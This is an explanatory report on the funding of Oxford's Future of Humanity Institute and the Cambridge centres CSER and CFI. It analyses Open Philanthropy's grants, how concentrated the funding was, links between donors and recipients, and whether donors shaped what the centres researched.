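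According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI planned to add £1 million of the grant to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the other £620,000 on new junior staff. The £620,000 was enough for eight researcher-years at the 2014 cost of £77,000 a year for a researcher with proper support.

Open Philanthropy put FHI's costs at around £1 million a year. If all other income had stopped, the old reserves would have lasted about four months and the new ones about sixteen. FHI itself expected to spend £1.3 million in 2017, which shortens both periods:

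| | Reserves of £327,000 | Reserves of £1,327,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of £1 million a year | 3.9 months | 15.9 months |
| Costs of £1.3 million a year | 3.0 months | 12.2 months |
| Three-year contracts FHI could guarantee | 1 | 5 |

Even a year was a great improvement on April 2014, when FHI had enough for seven weeks.

The larger sum in the last row let FHI offer more people jobs without waiting to hear about other grants. A three-year contract at £77,000 a year cost £231,000, so £327,000 would cover one contract if no other grant arrived, and £1.327 million would cover five. In practice FHI could offer more contracts than this, because some of the grants it applied for would come through. It could also tell a researcher whose grant was ending that there would be money until the next one began.

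A donor-funded reserve made sense for FHI because most of its income came from academic grants, which were large, irregular and hard to predict. According to Sandberg, one of them was a €2 million European Research Council award for a project on making decisions when the uncertainty is too great for ordinary methods. The council had rejected a bid from CSER a few years earlier.

FHI forecast that its funds and promised income would last until early 2020, even with three new hires. At £1.3 million a year, its costs until then would come to about £3.7 million. The new reserves and the £620,000 for junior staff add up to £1.95 million, so other grants must have been due to cover nearly half of that. By 2017 FHI no longer depended on each new grant to keep running, a year before it received the much larger award that people usually associate with its growth.

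### The case for FHI and the doubts about it

Nick Beckstead, who had left FHI to work for Open Philanthropy, investigated the 2017 grant. Much of his case for it rested on Bostrom. Beckstead considered *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on AI that far exceeds human abilities, to be FHI's most significant output so far and the best strategic analysis of the risks from advanced AI. An important possible benefit of the grant was that Bostrom would produce more work.

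Beckstead also found FHI's researchers philosophically sophisticated and impressively broad, and he valued their agreement with the aims of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy wanted that movement to grow, so the grant served two of its purposes. FHI worked with Google DeepMind, a leading AI company, and the two ran monthly seminars on AI safety. Open Philanthropy thought hiring Millett would fill an important gap in FHI's staff.

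Open Philanthropy had few alternatives to FHI. It knew of no other group with a comparable focus and track record on strategic questions about advanced AI. It also called FHI "shovel-ready", meaning that the institute could use money immediately. CSER and CFI existed by then, but CSER's first postdocs had started less than two years earlier and CFI was only just hiring.

Open Philanthropy's doubts were fairly blunt, considering that FHI's staff read them before publication. Junior researchers got little attention from senior staff, and Open Philanthropy thought more guidance might help them choose better projects or carry them out better. FHI had little experience of policy analysis or advocacy. Its technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology was limited, which could damage its credibility and lead it to miss important points, though recent hires were expected to help.

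Open Philanthropy also thought a large share of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom. His own work already had funding, and he gave junior staff little guidance, so more money might bring much less than a proportional increase in results. If Bostrom accounted for half of FHI's value, for example, doubling the rest of the staff would nearly double the institute's costs but raise its value by only 50%, or less if the new people were harder to supervise.

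This gives less reason to hope that the grant would increase Bostrom's output. If his work already had funding, another £1.6 million could help him only indirectly, most likely by saving him from having to raise money, which had been a serious drain on FHI's senior staff in 2014. A grant that goes mostly into reserves reduces the need for fundraising quite well, so the 2017 grant addressed Open Philanthropy's doubts better than a grant for rapid hiring would have.

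The 2018 award paid for rapid hiring, but Open Philanthropy published much less about its reasons than it had before, although Toner had written in March 2017 that it would be more likely to explain larger grants in detail. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes the biggest grant FHI ever received in a few short paragraphs, with no list of strengths or reservations. *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* says only that the pros and cons were similar to those in earlier accounts and that the committee's combined judgements set the amount. Nearly 90% of the $20 million came after the 2017 grant, but the published case for that money is essentially the one Beckstead made for £1.6 million.

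### How much was the 2018 award?

The £13.3 million usually cited for Open Philanthropy's donation to FHI is a maximum. The University of Oxford announced a donation of "up to" that amount in *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, with £6 million up front and the rest "contingent on hiring". It was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

Accounts of the grant soon omitted the words "up to". GovAI (2018), the annual report of FHI's AI governance team, says that Open Philanthropy had awarded FHI £13.3 million, and Sandberg's history gives the same figure.

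| Figure | As of | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, as announced | October 2018 | £13.3 million |
| Up-front commitment | October 2018 | £6 million |
| Committed | September 2019 | $12,066,810 (about £9.3 million) |
| Committed | January 2021 | $12,250,810 (about £9.4 million) |
| Maximum, as later revised | January 2021 | £13,428,434 |

The conversions assume $1.30 to the pound, which is roughly right for the period. Open Philanthropy committed about 70% of the maximum. It gives the maximum in pounds and the commitment in dollars, so the share looks like more than 90% to a reader who misses the change of currency. The September 2019 figure, a maximum of £13,328,434, comes from the version of the announcement published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. The later maximum is exactly £100,000 higher, which could be a small addition or a misprint.

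The Oxford Martin School's version of the announcement (2018) lists Good Ventures alongside Open Philanthropy. Their money comes from the same fortune, although the listing makes it look as if FHI had two donors.

By September 2019, Open Philanthropy had added about £3.3 million in commitments to its original £6 million, so FHI was hiring quickly enough to receive the conditional money. Over the next sixteen months the total rose by only $184,000. The faculty's 2020 hiring freeze probably explains much of the slowdown, although the award's three-year term was also running out.

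The amount FHI spent was lower again. Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent but gives no figure.

He also describes Open Philanthropy's money as generous and unrestricted, which fits the 2017 grant better than the later ones. The 2018 package funded named areas of research, with the largest parts going to a training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity researchers and the AI governance team. The 2020 and 2021 grants were for particular programmes. General support made up only about a tenth of the $20 million. FHI's staff may not have felt restricted, because the money was for things they already wanted to do, but they could not have freely moved it to other work.

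### What the money built

FHI was preparing to grow well before the 2018 award. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) reports that the institute had secured 50% more office space, to share with a proposed Institute for Effective Altruism, and planned to divide its research management into more self-contained units. By the autumn, according to another update (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017), Cotton-Barratt was planning to train researchers and Andrew Snyder-Beattie was setting up a larger biosecurity team. Allan Dafoe had taken a year's leave from Yale to work on AI strategy at FHI.

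Open Philanthropy's largest grant mostly expanded teams and plans that already existed. It was also suited to addressing the weaknesses identified in 2017, because each of its three main parts had a leader other than Bostrom to whom junior staff could turn for guidance.

At the end of 2017, FHI launched its Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which became its largest team. GovAI had five full-time researchers in 2018 and seven in 2019, when it chose five of more than 250 applicants for its first summer fellowship (GovAI, 2019). By 2020 it had nine researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators, and its academic publications had risen from nine to fifteen in a year (GovAI, 2020).

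Besides its work on China, the team studied American public opinion and technical standards. Under the Windfall Clause, one of its best-known proposals, AI companies would promise to share their profits with the world if those profits became a very large part of the global economy. Open Philanthropy had found this kind of policy work lacking at FHI in 2017.

The new money contributed little to some of the team's most prominent early work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that more than 50 news outlets covered, grew out of a workshop that FHI held with CSER and CFI in early 2017. A survey asking AI researchers when machines would outperform people was finished within a few months of the 2017 grant. The team had other funders, including FLI, the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council, though in its 2019 report it thanked Open Philanthropy "especially".

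In early 2017, soon after he was hired, Millett briefed the World Health Organization on which pathogens to prioritise. By the autumn he and colleagues had published two papers in the journal *Health Security*. The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) reports that four of its researchers attended the annual UN meeting on biological weapons that December.

The team's best-known contribution was to notice the coronavirus outbreak in early 2020 and tell colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers also set up a forecasting project that advised officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Open Philanthropy had identified the lack of biosecurity expertise more than three years before the pandemic, and addressing it was probably one of the best uses of its money. The first £88,922 was by far the smallest part of the cost of building the team.

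FHI often felt that job applicants were too narrowly specialised and not interested enough in connecting their work with other people's, so in 2018 it started the Research Scholars Programme, which let promising young researchers spend two years at the institute. Open Philanthropy's 2018 award covered the programme's costs until 2021.

*What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, a post by the programme's project manager, reports that nineteen people had joined the programme by the time FHI advertised for a third group. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* describes two further grants in May 2020, totalling £1,298,023, for hiring future scholars. At £77,000 per person per year, the grants would pay for about eight people for two years, or roughly one more group.

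When the first ten scholars left the programme, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* listed the plans of those willing to make them public. One was going to a research centre on emerging technology and another to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI. A third, Cassidy Nelson, was staying at FHI as acting co-leader of the biotechnology team. The programme therefore trained people for other organisations as well as FHI, which was part of its purpose.

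The 2018 award included full funding for up to eight doctoral (DPhil) students, and in February 2020 Open Philanthropy added $939,263 for new places. The students came from subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. The funding let FHI bring in people from outside philosophy, where its senior appointments had often run into trouble with the faculty.

The institute also took on 27 summer fellows in 2020, from about 300 applicants, for six weeks of remote research. *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* reports that each fellow normally had a mentor, so at least in this programme FHI was giving junior researchers the attention that Open Philanthropy had found missing. In 2021, Open Philanthropy granted $3,121,861 for two years of FHI's early-career programmes, almost twice as much as it had granted for scholars the year before.

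FHI grew from twelve staff in 2014 to a peak of about 40. By October 2019, people had crammed desks into every available space. At FHI's 2014 rates, 40 staff would have cost between £2.2 million and £3.1 million a year, depending on how much support and travel the figure includes. In its 2018 award, Open Philanthropy committed £9.4 million over three years, or £3.1 million a year, which was enough to pay for the entire institute at its largest. FHI also still had its other grants.

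## How concentrated the funding was and how donors and recipients were connected

Open Philanthropy could have paid for all of FHI at its peak, yet a list of the institute's funders looks fairly varied. To measure how much an organisation relies on a few sources, it helps to borrow the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Write each funder's share of income as a fraction, square it and add up the squares. One divided by the total is the effective number of funders:

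H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², and effective number = 1 ÷ H

With two equal funders, the index is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the effective number of funders is 2. If one pays 90% and the other 10%, the index is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the effective number falls to 1.2. Small donors hardly affect the result, which is reasonable because a centre can lose one without much harm.

### FHI before and after 2017

The 60/20/20 split that Sandberg gives for 2005 to 2016 produces an index of 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, or 2.3 effective funders. This counts all the private donors as one funder, but FHI reported about ten private gifts between 2008 and 2010, and Timelines Wiki lists three unnamed philanthropists and the Bright Horizons Foundation among the donors for 2008–2009. Ten equal donors sharing the last 20% would raise the effective number only to 2.5.

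The grants missing from the split change the result more. FLI's $1.8 million and the European Research Council's €2 million were together worth about £2.7 million. Adding them to the known sterling sums lowers the Martin School's share to 35% and raises the effective number of funders to 4.3. That number is too high for the decade as a whole, because both grants came near its end and paid for work that continued well after 2016. For most of its first ten years, FHI probably had between two and three effective funders.

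The Oxford Martin School says it stopped providing funding in 2015. Open Philanthropy made its first grant in 2016 and soon became a far more dominant funder than the school had been.

| Source | Known awards to FHI, 2017–2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $20,323,583 | 93.1% |
| Tallinn, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own account | $979,000 | 4.5% |
| Future of Life Institute | $501,000 | 2.3% |
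| Jed McCaleb | $34,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | $21,837,583 | 100% |

The first row excludes the 2016 biosecurity grant but includes the $400,000 for administration that Open Philanthropy paid through another charity. FLI's row includes Dafoe's 2018 award. The concentration index is 0.87, equivalent to 1.2 funders of equal size.

The table shows awards rather than spending, and FHI left a large part of the biggest award unspent. It omits the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and any unpublished gifts. It may also omit money from the Future of Humanity Foundation, a separate charity that existed partly to support FHI, according to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation*.

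None of this would probably change the conclusion. The effective number of funders would still be only 1.7 if FHI had received all of the research council's €2 million in these years, Leverhulme had paid for three Oxford researchers throughout, and half of the 2018 award had gone unspent. If FHI spent everything Open Philanthropy awarded, it would have needed at least $8.4 million from other donors to reach two effective funders, even if that money came from many tiny donations. The other donors in the table gave $1.5 million.

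A better score on the index does not necessarily mean lower financial risk. FHI could have improved its score by turning down most of the 2018 award, but it would have had less money.

### CSER and CFI

The records for Cambridge are much less complete. CSER's known income up to 2022 consists of about £3 million from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, £668,145 from the Isaac Newton Trust and roughly £345,000 from Tallinn. The missing sums include the early gifts from Wage and Elenowitz, Cambridge's share of the funding for its joint centre with FHI, and the matching funds for the Isaac Newton Trust's grant.

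Besides the Isaac Newton Trust and Templeton, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thank five donors with no obvious financial connection to Tallinn. The table's second and third rows are based on a guess that these five provided the matching funds in equal amounts, and that the match equalled the trust's grant.

| Money counted | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| CSER, known awards, 2012–2022 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
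| CSER, with the assumed match | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| CSER, awards from 2019 only, with the assumed match | 0.27 | 3.8 |
| CFI, Leverhulme grant only | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| CFI, with an assumed £1 million from Templeton | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| All three centres, known awards, 2005–2022 | 0.25 | 3.9 |

CSER seems to have become less dependent on one funder in the same years that FHI became more so. Templeton paid for most of CSER's first research programme but provided less than half of the later income counted here. CFI's funding was about as concentrated as FHI's, though its main funder had committed the money for ten years, and the index doesn't account for how long a grant lasts.

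Open Philanthropy and the Leverhulme Trust provided about two-thirds of all the money in the last row, some of which went to CFI's partners elsewhere. The group as a whole had nearly four effective funders, but each centre was more vulnerable to losing a funder than that figure suggests. Leverhulme's money for CFI, for example, was of little use to FHI when it needed to replace a grant.

### Tracing the money to its source

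A grant can pass through several organisations before reaching a researcher. In 2019, Tallinn's money reached CSER through BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. BERI had other donors, but they gave much less. Besides Tallinn's large gift of December 2017, Timelines Wiki lists two other gifts of $100,000 each.

| Name on the grant | Original source |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
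| BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Tallinn |
| FLI's 2015 competition | Musk, about 82%; Open Philanthropy, about 18% |
| FLI's 2018 competition | Musk |

FLI also depended on some of these donors. Besides contributing to the competition, Open Philanthropy gave FLI five general support grants totalling $726,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $630,000 to FLI in 2019 and 2020 from Tallinn and the fund's own account. FLI could therefore appear as a third funder of a university centre, beside Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, while those two were helping to pay FLI's running costs.

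The records of FHI's funding between 2017 and 2022 contain at least nine names: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Effective Ventures (the charity that passed on the administration grant), FLI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, BERI, Founders Pledge, Tallinn and McCaleb. Nearly all the money came from four sources: Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn, Musk, and McCaleb.

The effect on the index of counting connected donors separately depends on the size of their gifts. Treating Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as separate donors barely changes FHI's score, because together they gave under 5% of the total. Treating Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as independent donors of equal size, however, would give FHI 2.3 effective funders, about twice the correct figure. They were not independent, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy said that finding donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz was not a major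 priority.

The two main private donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, now also share a selection process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists them as joint sources of dozens of grants in its 2026 round. Coefficient Giving still makes grants separately, but applicants in this field are less likely than before to get two independent opinions.

### People with more than one role

Tallinn co-founded CSER and FLI, gave to both, and gave to FHI. He is also an investor in technology companies and a former director of DeepMind, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile on the website of a Singapore government conference on AI. He therefore had connections to a donor organisation (FLI), two recipients (CSER and FHI) and one of the companies whose work they studied. DeepMind also worked with FHI on AI safety. There is no sign that Tallinn used his grants to help DeepMind, and his support for critics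 of AI development would be hard to explain if that was his aim.

Musk was an adviser to CSER when he paid for the competition that funded the joint Oxford-Cambridge centre. CSER's other advisers included Max Tegmark, who had co-founded FLI with Tallinn, and Hermann Hauser, whose family foundation later gave to CSER. Stuart Russell, another adviser, won one of FLI's 2015 grants and then led CFI's branch at Berkeley.

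The recipients were closely connected too. Bostrom directed FHI, the joint centre and CFI's Oxford branch, and Ó hÉigeartaigh managed FHI before becoming CSER's first executive director. FHI and CSER sometimes competed for donors, but their staff also applied for grants together.

The clearest conflict of interest was in the 2015 competition. Daniel Dewey was closely involved in running it while he was a research fellow at FHI, which had entered. He was also one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts at FLI, and a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision to contribute. FHI researchers won 28% of the money, counting the centre they shared with Cambridge. Outside experts and a panel ranked the proposals, and nothing published suggests that Dewey influenced the result.

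Open Philanthropy disclosed this at the time, along with much else. In the account of the grant that GiveWell published, it listed these connections between its staff and the applicants:

- Five applicants worked for FHI or had been associated with it. Beckstead was a former employee, was still a research associate there, and had friends among the staff.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism had submitted two proposals, and Beckstead was one of its trustees.
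- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had also submitted two. Its former director now worked for GiveWell, and its current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.
- One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff.
- Another was a long-standing donor to GiveWell.

In its 2015 account of a $1.2 million grant to FLI, Open Philanthropy disclosed its analysts' living arrangements, which few funders would do, but it was much less forthcoming about larger grants. Beckstead investigated both the 2017 grant to FHI and the 2018 award, which was ten times the size of the FLI grant. Open Philanthropy names him as the investigator in its published accounts of both, but does not mention that he had worked at FHI. To learn that, a reader would have needed to find the 2015 account of the FLI grant.

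### Expertise and independence

The case for tolerating these ties is that hardly anyone else knew the subject. In 2015, a funder who wanted advice on the long-term risks of AI had to ask people who worked on them, and most of those people worked for possible grantees or had friends who did. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* presents advising philanthropic funders as one of the ways CSER's researchers had helped to shape the field.

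Beckstead's experience also seems to have made him a better critic. An outsider could have learned from FHI's publications how much it relied on Bostrom, but would probably have struggled to find out how little guidance its junior researchers got.

The argument against such close ties is that several approvals from the same circle are worth less than they appear. By 2021 FHI had won support from FLI, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. The people behind these decisions knew one another, had worked together and in some cases funded one another, so their judgements were less independent than an outside donor might have assumed. If they shared a mistaken view of which risks mattered, another review by the same people was unlikely to correct it. Open Philanthropy also worried that other donors overestimated how thoroughly it had investigated its grantees, which makes the problem more serious.

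The ties probably helped donors more in choosing between projects than in deciding how much money the field deserved. Someone who has spent years at FHI can tell a strong proposal on AI strategy from a weak one, but is unlikely to conclude that the subject is a poor use of $20 million. The European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust were better placed to judge that, because they compared this work with proposals from other subjects. Both gave substantial grants, so FHI's reputation did not depend only on people connected to it. But the council's €2 million is little evidence that FHI could make good use of ten times as much.

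Open Philanthropy could have kept its knowledgeable investigators and added a reviewer with no connection to FHI. In 2019 it set up a committee that brought in outside advisers, but by then it had already made the largest award.

### How much of a budget one funder should supply

GiveWell had a stricter rule for itself than Open Philanthropy applied to FHI. In 2013 it decided to ask Good Ventures for no more than 20% of GiveWell's operating budget. It later kept that limit for its charity recommendations but raised it to 50% for the costs of Open Philanthropy, which it was still running (GiveWell 2015). The two programs each made up about half of GiveWell's expenses, so Good Ventures could pay for about 35% of the total.

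Open Philanthropy never had a fixed limit on its share of a grantee's income. Holden Karnofsky said in an interview that it was nervous about supplying more than half of an organisation's income, but did so for many effective altruism organisations and sometimes supplied 95%. He considered this unhealthy because the grantee answers to only one group and has nowhere else to turn if it offends that group. Open Philanthropy sometimes calculated a "fair share" by estimating how much money all suitable donors had available for an organisation. It then contributed in proportion to its own part of that total, which was often about two-thirds.

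A grantee that gets two-thirds of its money from one funder has at most 2.25 effective funders, and one that gets 95% has 1.1. FHI had 1.2, close to the 95% case. FHI would have had to raise about $10 million from other sources for Open Philanthropy's $20.3 million to be only two-thirds of its funding. If it had raised only the $1.5 million from other sources shown in the table, a strict two-thirds limit would have cut Open Philanthropy's contribution to about $3 million.

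## Whether donors shaped what was researched

Open Philanthropy supplied about 93% of FHI's known new money between 2017 and 2022, so it had the power to decide much of what the institute studied, but that doesn't mean it used that power. A donor can influence research by telling researchers what to study, by choosing people who already agree with it and then leaving them alone, or by paying for some teams to grow while others stay small. It can also influence research without doing anything, if researchers avoid writing things they think might annoy it.

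Each of these should leave different evidence:

| Route | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Work on a subject starts when the money arrives and stops when it runs out |
| Selection | Researchers held their views before the grant, and the donor turned down people with other views |
| Enlargement | The subjects stay much the same, but the funded teams grow faster than the rest |
| Self-censorship | Researchers drop or soften their work for fear of losing money, and people who don't need the money are more critical |

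Selection by donors and self-censorship by researchers are hard to detect because the best evidence would be rejected applications and unwritten papers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, lists only the applicants it supported.

The clearest case of a funder directing research at FHI is the insurance project that Amlin paid for. FHI took up the project when the money came and later handed it to another part of Oxford. The European Union's ENHANCE grant also required results, but on a subject that FHI's founders already cared about.

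### FHI's turn to AI

FHI's largest change of direction was its move from human enhancement to AI. If donors interested in AI had caused the change, their money should have arrived first. Most of it came years later:

| Date | Work on AI at FHI | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Bostrom starts a book on existential risk, and the AI chapter keeps growing | |
| January 2011 | First conference devoted to AI | |
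| 2011 | Stuart Armstrong is hired to work on technical AI safety | FHI wins the Martin School's Future of Technology grant |
| 2012 | Daniel Dewey is hired to work on technical AI safety; second AI conference | |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | |
| 2015 | | Future of Life Institute awards |
| 2017–2018 | Governance of AI Program launched and expanded | Open Philanthropy's two largest grants |

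Bostrom was interested in the subject before the institute existed. Sandberg mentions a 1997 paper in which Bostrom predicted that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. By January 2011 Bostrom had an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* to circulate at FHI's conference, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind was a speaker.

Two smaller sources of money make donors' influence harder to judge. Alexander Tamas's gift paid for Dewey's fellowship, so a private donor was supporting one of the first two technical researchers before the big AI grants. The Martin School's grant, which arrived in the same year as Armstrong, was for studying long-range technological change and its effects on society, which covered AI without singling it out. The most widely cited result was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might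 threaten 47% of jobs, a subject far removed from superintelligence. Sandberg says the programme developed in unexpected directions. But it also brought in the philosopher Vincent Müller, to whom Sandberg gives much of the credit for FHI's later AI conferences. The Martin School's money therefore seems to have helped FHI do more on AI after Bostrom had turned to it.

Improvements in the technology are a simpler explanation for FHI's choice of AI than the hope of attracting donors. Ough writes that FHI's staff began to spend more time on AI in the early 2010s, as a long period of slow progress in the field was ending. In 2009, AI would have been an odd choice for attracting donors. Musk's pledge was still six years away. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, the AI safety researcher whose Cambridge group Tallinn later funded, as saying that until quite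 recently most academics considered AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values) "very fringe".

It is easier to show that research influenced donors than that donors influenced research. According to Ough, Musk publicly praised *Superintelligence* before he gave money, and Sandberg reports that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. Tallinn became interested in the subject by reading Yudkowsky. So when a donor and a researcher share an opinion, the donor may well have got it from the researcher.

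James Martin seems to have influenced the research with his original gift by choosing Bostrom rather than by telling him what to study. Bostrom had been writing about existential risk since at least 2001, and Martin produced a documentary that featured him.

### Teams that grew after the money came

There is much stronger evidence that donors enlarged existing areas of research. FHI had included engineered pandemics among its subjects for years before it used Open Philanthropy's first grant to hire Piers Millett and later grants to build a biosecurity team. The governance team nearly doubled in size in the two years after Open Philanthropy's largest award.

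Both teams nevertheless worked on questions that FHI had raised before the money came. Bostrom and his colleagues had written about information hazards, true information that could do harm if it spread. In 2019 Millett, Anders Sandberg and others applied the idea to biotechnology, where a published method for making a vaccine might also help someone make a weapon. FHI's governance work started from the view that a technical solution to AI safety would not be enough if companies and governments didn't use it. Carrick Flynn and Allan Dafoe had begun setting up the team in 2016, with help from FLI's grant.

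Even with Open Philanthropy's help, the governance team's seven full-time researchers made up less than a fifth of the institute's staff of about 40 in 2019. Sandberg writes that as the money increased, people could start their own groups within FHI and run them largely independently. He also mentions a team on population ethics, the study of how to value the lives of people who may or may not come to exist.

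FHI took up whole brain emulation, the copying of human minds onto computers, about as early as it took up AI. It held a workshop on the subject in 2007 and published its roadmap the next year. No large donor to FHI made emulation a priority, and Sandberg says the field has remained small and specialised, though growing. AI safety attracted far more money and people. Donors may explain much of that difference, but AI was also advancing faster and had obvious commercial uses, so it would probably have drawn more researchers anyway.

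Covid-19 redirected the biosecurity researchers more abruptly than any donor did, and they began studying it almost at once. In a 2021 article, Jan Brauner and colleagues estimated how much different government measures had reduced transmission. Sandberg ranks the article among the ten most cited in the history of the journal *Science*. Open Philanthropy had funded people who could do such work, but nobody had planned the project.

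Some of FHI's research is hard to connect to any donor's wishes, and an institute closely directed by its donors would not have had much room for it. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that current uncertainties make it quite plausible that the universe is otherwise empty, so we should not be very surprised to see no aliens. Ough reports that Sandberg also used the office whiteboards to consider what music would be like with more than one dimension of time.

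The money's effect on how FHI's staff worked is clearer than its effect on their beliefs. As funding from sympathetic donors grew, the early pressure to publish in traditional academic ways decreased. Ough also notes that researchers had no duty to teach. In these respects, donors demanded less of them than the conventional academic system had.

### The three centres around 2019

If funders decided what the centres studied, centres with different funders should have studied different subjects, and a centre that changed funders should have changed subjects.

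| | FHI | CSER | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder | Open Philanthropy | Templeton, with several others | Leverhulme Trust |
| Leaders' backgrounds | Philosophy, neuroscience, engineering | Philosophy, astronomy, computing | Philosophy, machine learning |
| Work on AI | Governance, technical safety, forecasts | Risks and misuse, partly with CFI | Alignment, fairness, democracy, stories about AI |
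| Other work | Biosecurity, ethics, the very long-term future | Biosecurity, biodiversity, climate | None outside AI |

The differences between funders roughly match the differences between centres. Open Philanthropy cared about AI and pandemics, and FHI grew most in those two areas. The Leverhulme Trust wanted projects that crossed disciplines, and CFI's AI research extended to literature and politics.

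But the research matches the leaders' interests at least as well as the donors', and in most cases the leaders' interests came first. Partha Dasgupta, the sustainability economist, helped lead CSER's unsuccessful European bid in 2013, so its leaders were interested in the environment before Templeton or the Grantham Foundation gave it money. Templeton then paid for both of CSER's main programmes, so a change of funder cannot explain why the second was so much broader than the first, and CSER's new staff are a likelier reason.

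FHI, by contrast, kept working on existential risk, AI and the distant future while its main funder changed from the Martin School to Open Philanthropy. Bostrom remained director throughout the change. Tallinn gave to both FHI and CSER, which stayed quite different from each other.

The host departments also influenced what was researched. FHI was part of a philosophy faculty that was reluctant to appoint senior people from other disciplines. CSER and CFI developed alongside CRASSH, whose staff were used to large humanities projects. A proposal on how different cultures imagine AI would have been more natural at CRASSH than at FHI, regardless of who funded it.

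On balance, the founders and their disciplines explain the differences between the centres better than the funders do. The comparison covers only three centres, though, and the explanations overlap. Tallinn was both a founder and a funder of CSER. Leaders also choose which funders to approach and tailor proposals to them. Even with the same leaders, CFI could have had a narrower remit if a donor mainly concerned with extinction had offered the £10 million.

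### Evidence from other sciences

Funders' influence is easier to study in biomedical research, which has many scientists and more than one large funder. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports individual scientists for five years at a time, usually renews at least once, and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, generally pays for a defined project and is less forgiving if it fails.

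The economists followed about 70 Hughes investigators and about 400 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and relied on the usual grants. They weighted the second group to resemble the first, then compared how each group's work changed after the Hughes appointments. The Hughes money raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% for citations by 96%. The Hughes investigators also had more flops and moved further into subjects new to them.

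The evidence on Hughes institute investigators supports the idea that long, flexible funding gives researchers room to explore, which strengthens the case for Tamas's fellowship and CFI's ten-year grant. It applies less well to FHI as a whole, because FHI's contracts usually lasted two or three years and most of Open Philanthropy's money was for named areas or programmes. Flexible money also gives researchers less freedom when only one donor offers it. A biologist who loses the Hughes institute's support can apply to the NIH, but a researcher on AI strategy who lost Open Philanthropy's support in 2019 had few other places to go. The study's weighting may also have missed some of the promise that led the Hughes institute to choose its investigators.

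In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied what it takes to change a scientist's subject. The NIH sometimes sets aside money for a particular topic and invites applications. Myers measured how closely each invitation resembled a scientist's previous work and looked at who applied. Scientists strongly preferred topics near their own, and attracting them to even slightly different ones took a large increase in expected funding. The extra expense may still have been worthwhile, because the scientists who pursued targeted grants appeared to be more productive.

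If existential-risk researchers were reluctant to change topics, it would be expensive for a donor to direct what they studied. A donor would do better to find people who already wanted to do the work, or to train new researchers. Open Philanthropy mostly did both, by funding teams and early-career programmes.

FHI's researchers could probably change subjects more easily than biologists could. They had no laboratories to refit, and Ough reports that Bostrom looked for general thinking ability and a willingness to work in areas without a clear method. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist, had moved to work on insurance models for Amlin. A donor could have used this flexibility to redirect the institute. According to the records, Amlin did so openly, while Open Philanthropy mostly paid for plans that FHI already had.

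### Choosing people who already agree

Donors can influence a field by selecting people long before anyone applies for a grant. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) asked how people concerned with AI safety formed and maintained a community. They used the idea of an epistemic culture, the shared habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Their qualitative study examined four places where the community develops its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its findings on close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

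Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety research from the same forums. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. By the time such a student applied to a donor in the effective altruism movement for funding, the two would already share many beliefs, even though the donor had not demanded any of them.

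FHI was part of this cycle because its staff wrote the book and helped to found effective altruism, the movement's donors funded FHI, and FHI trained some of the next researchers. Sandberg says that FHI gave effective altruism many of its ideas about existential risk, and that effective altruism encouraged FHI to choose topics where its own work would make the most difference. Ord was on FHI's staff and helping to start the movement years before Open Philanthropy made its first grant, so FHI did not adopt these views to please that funder.

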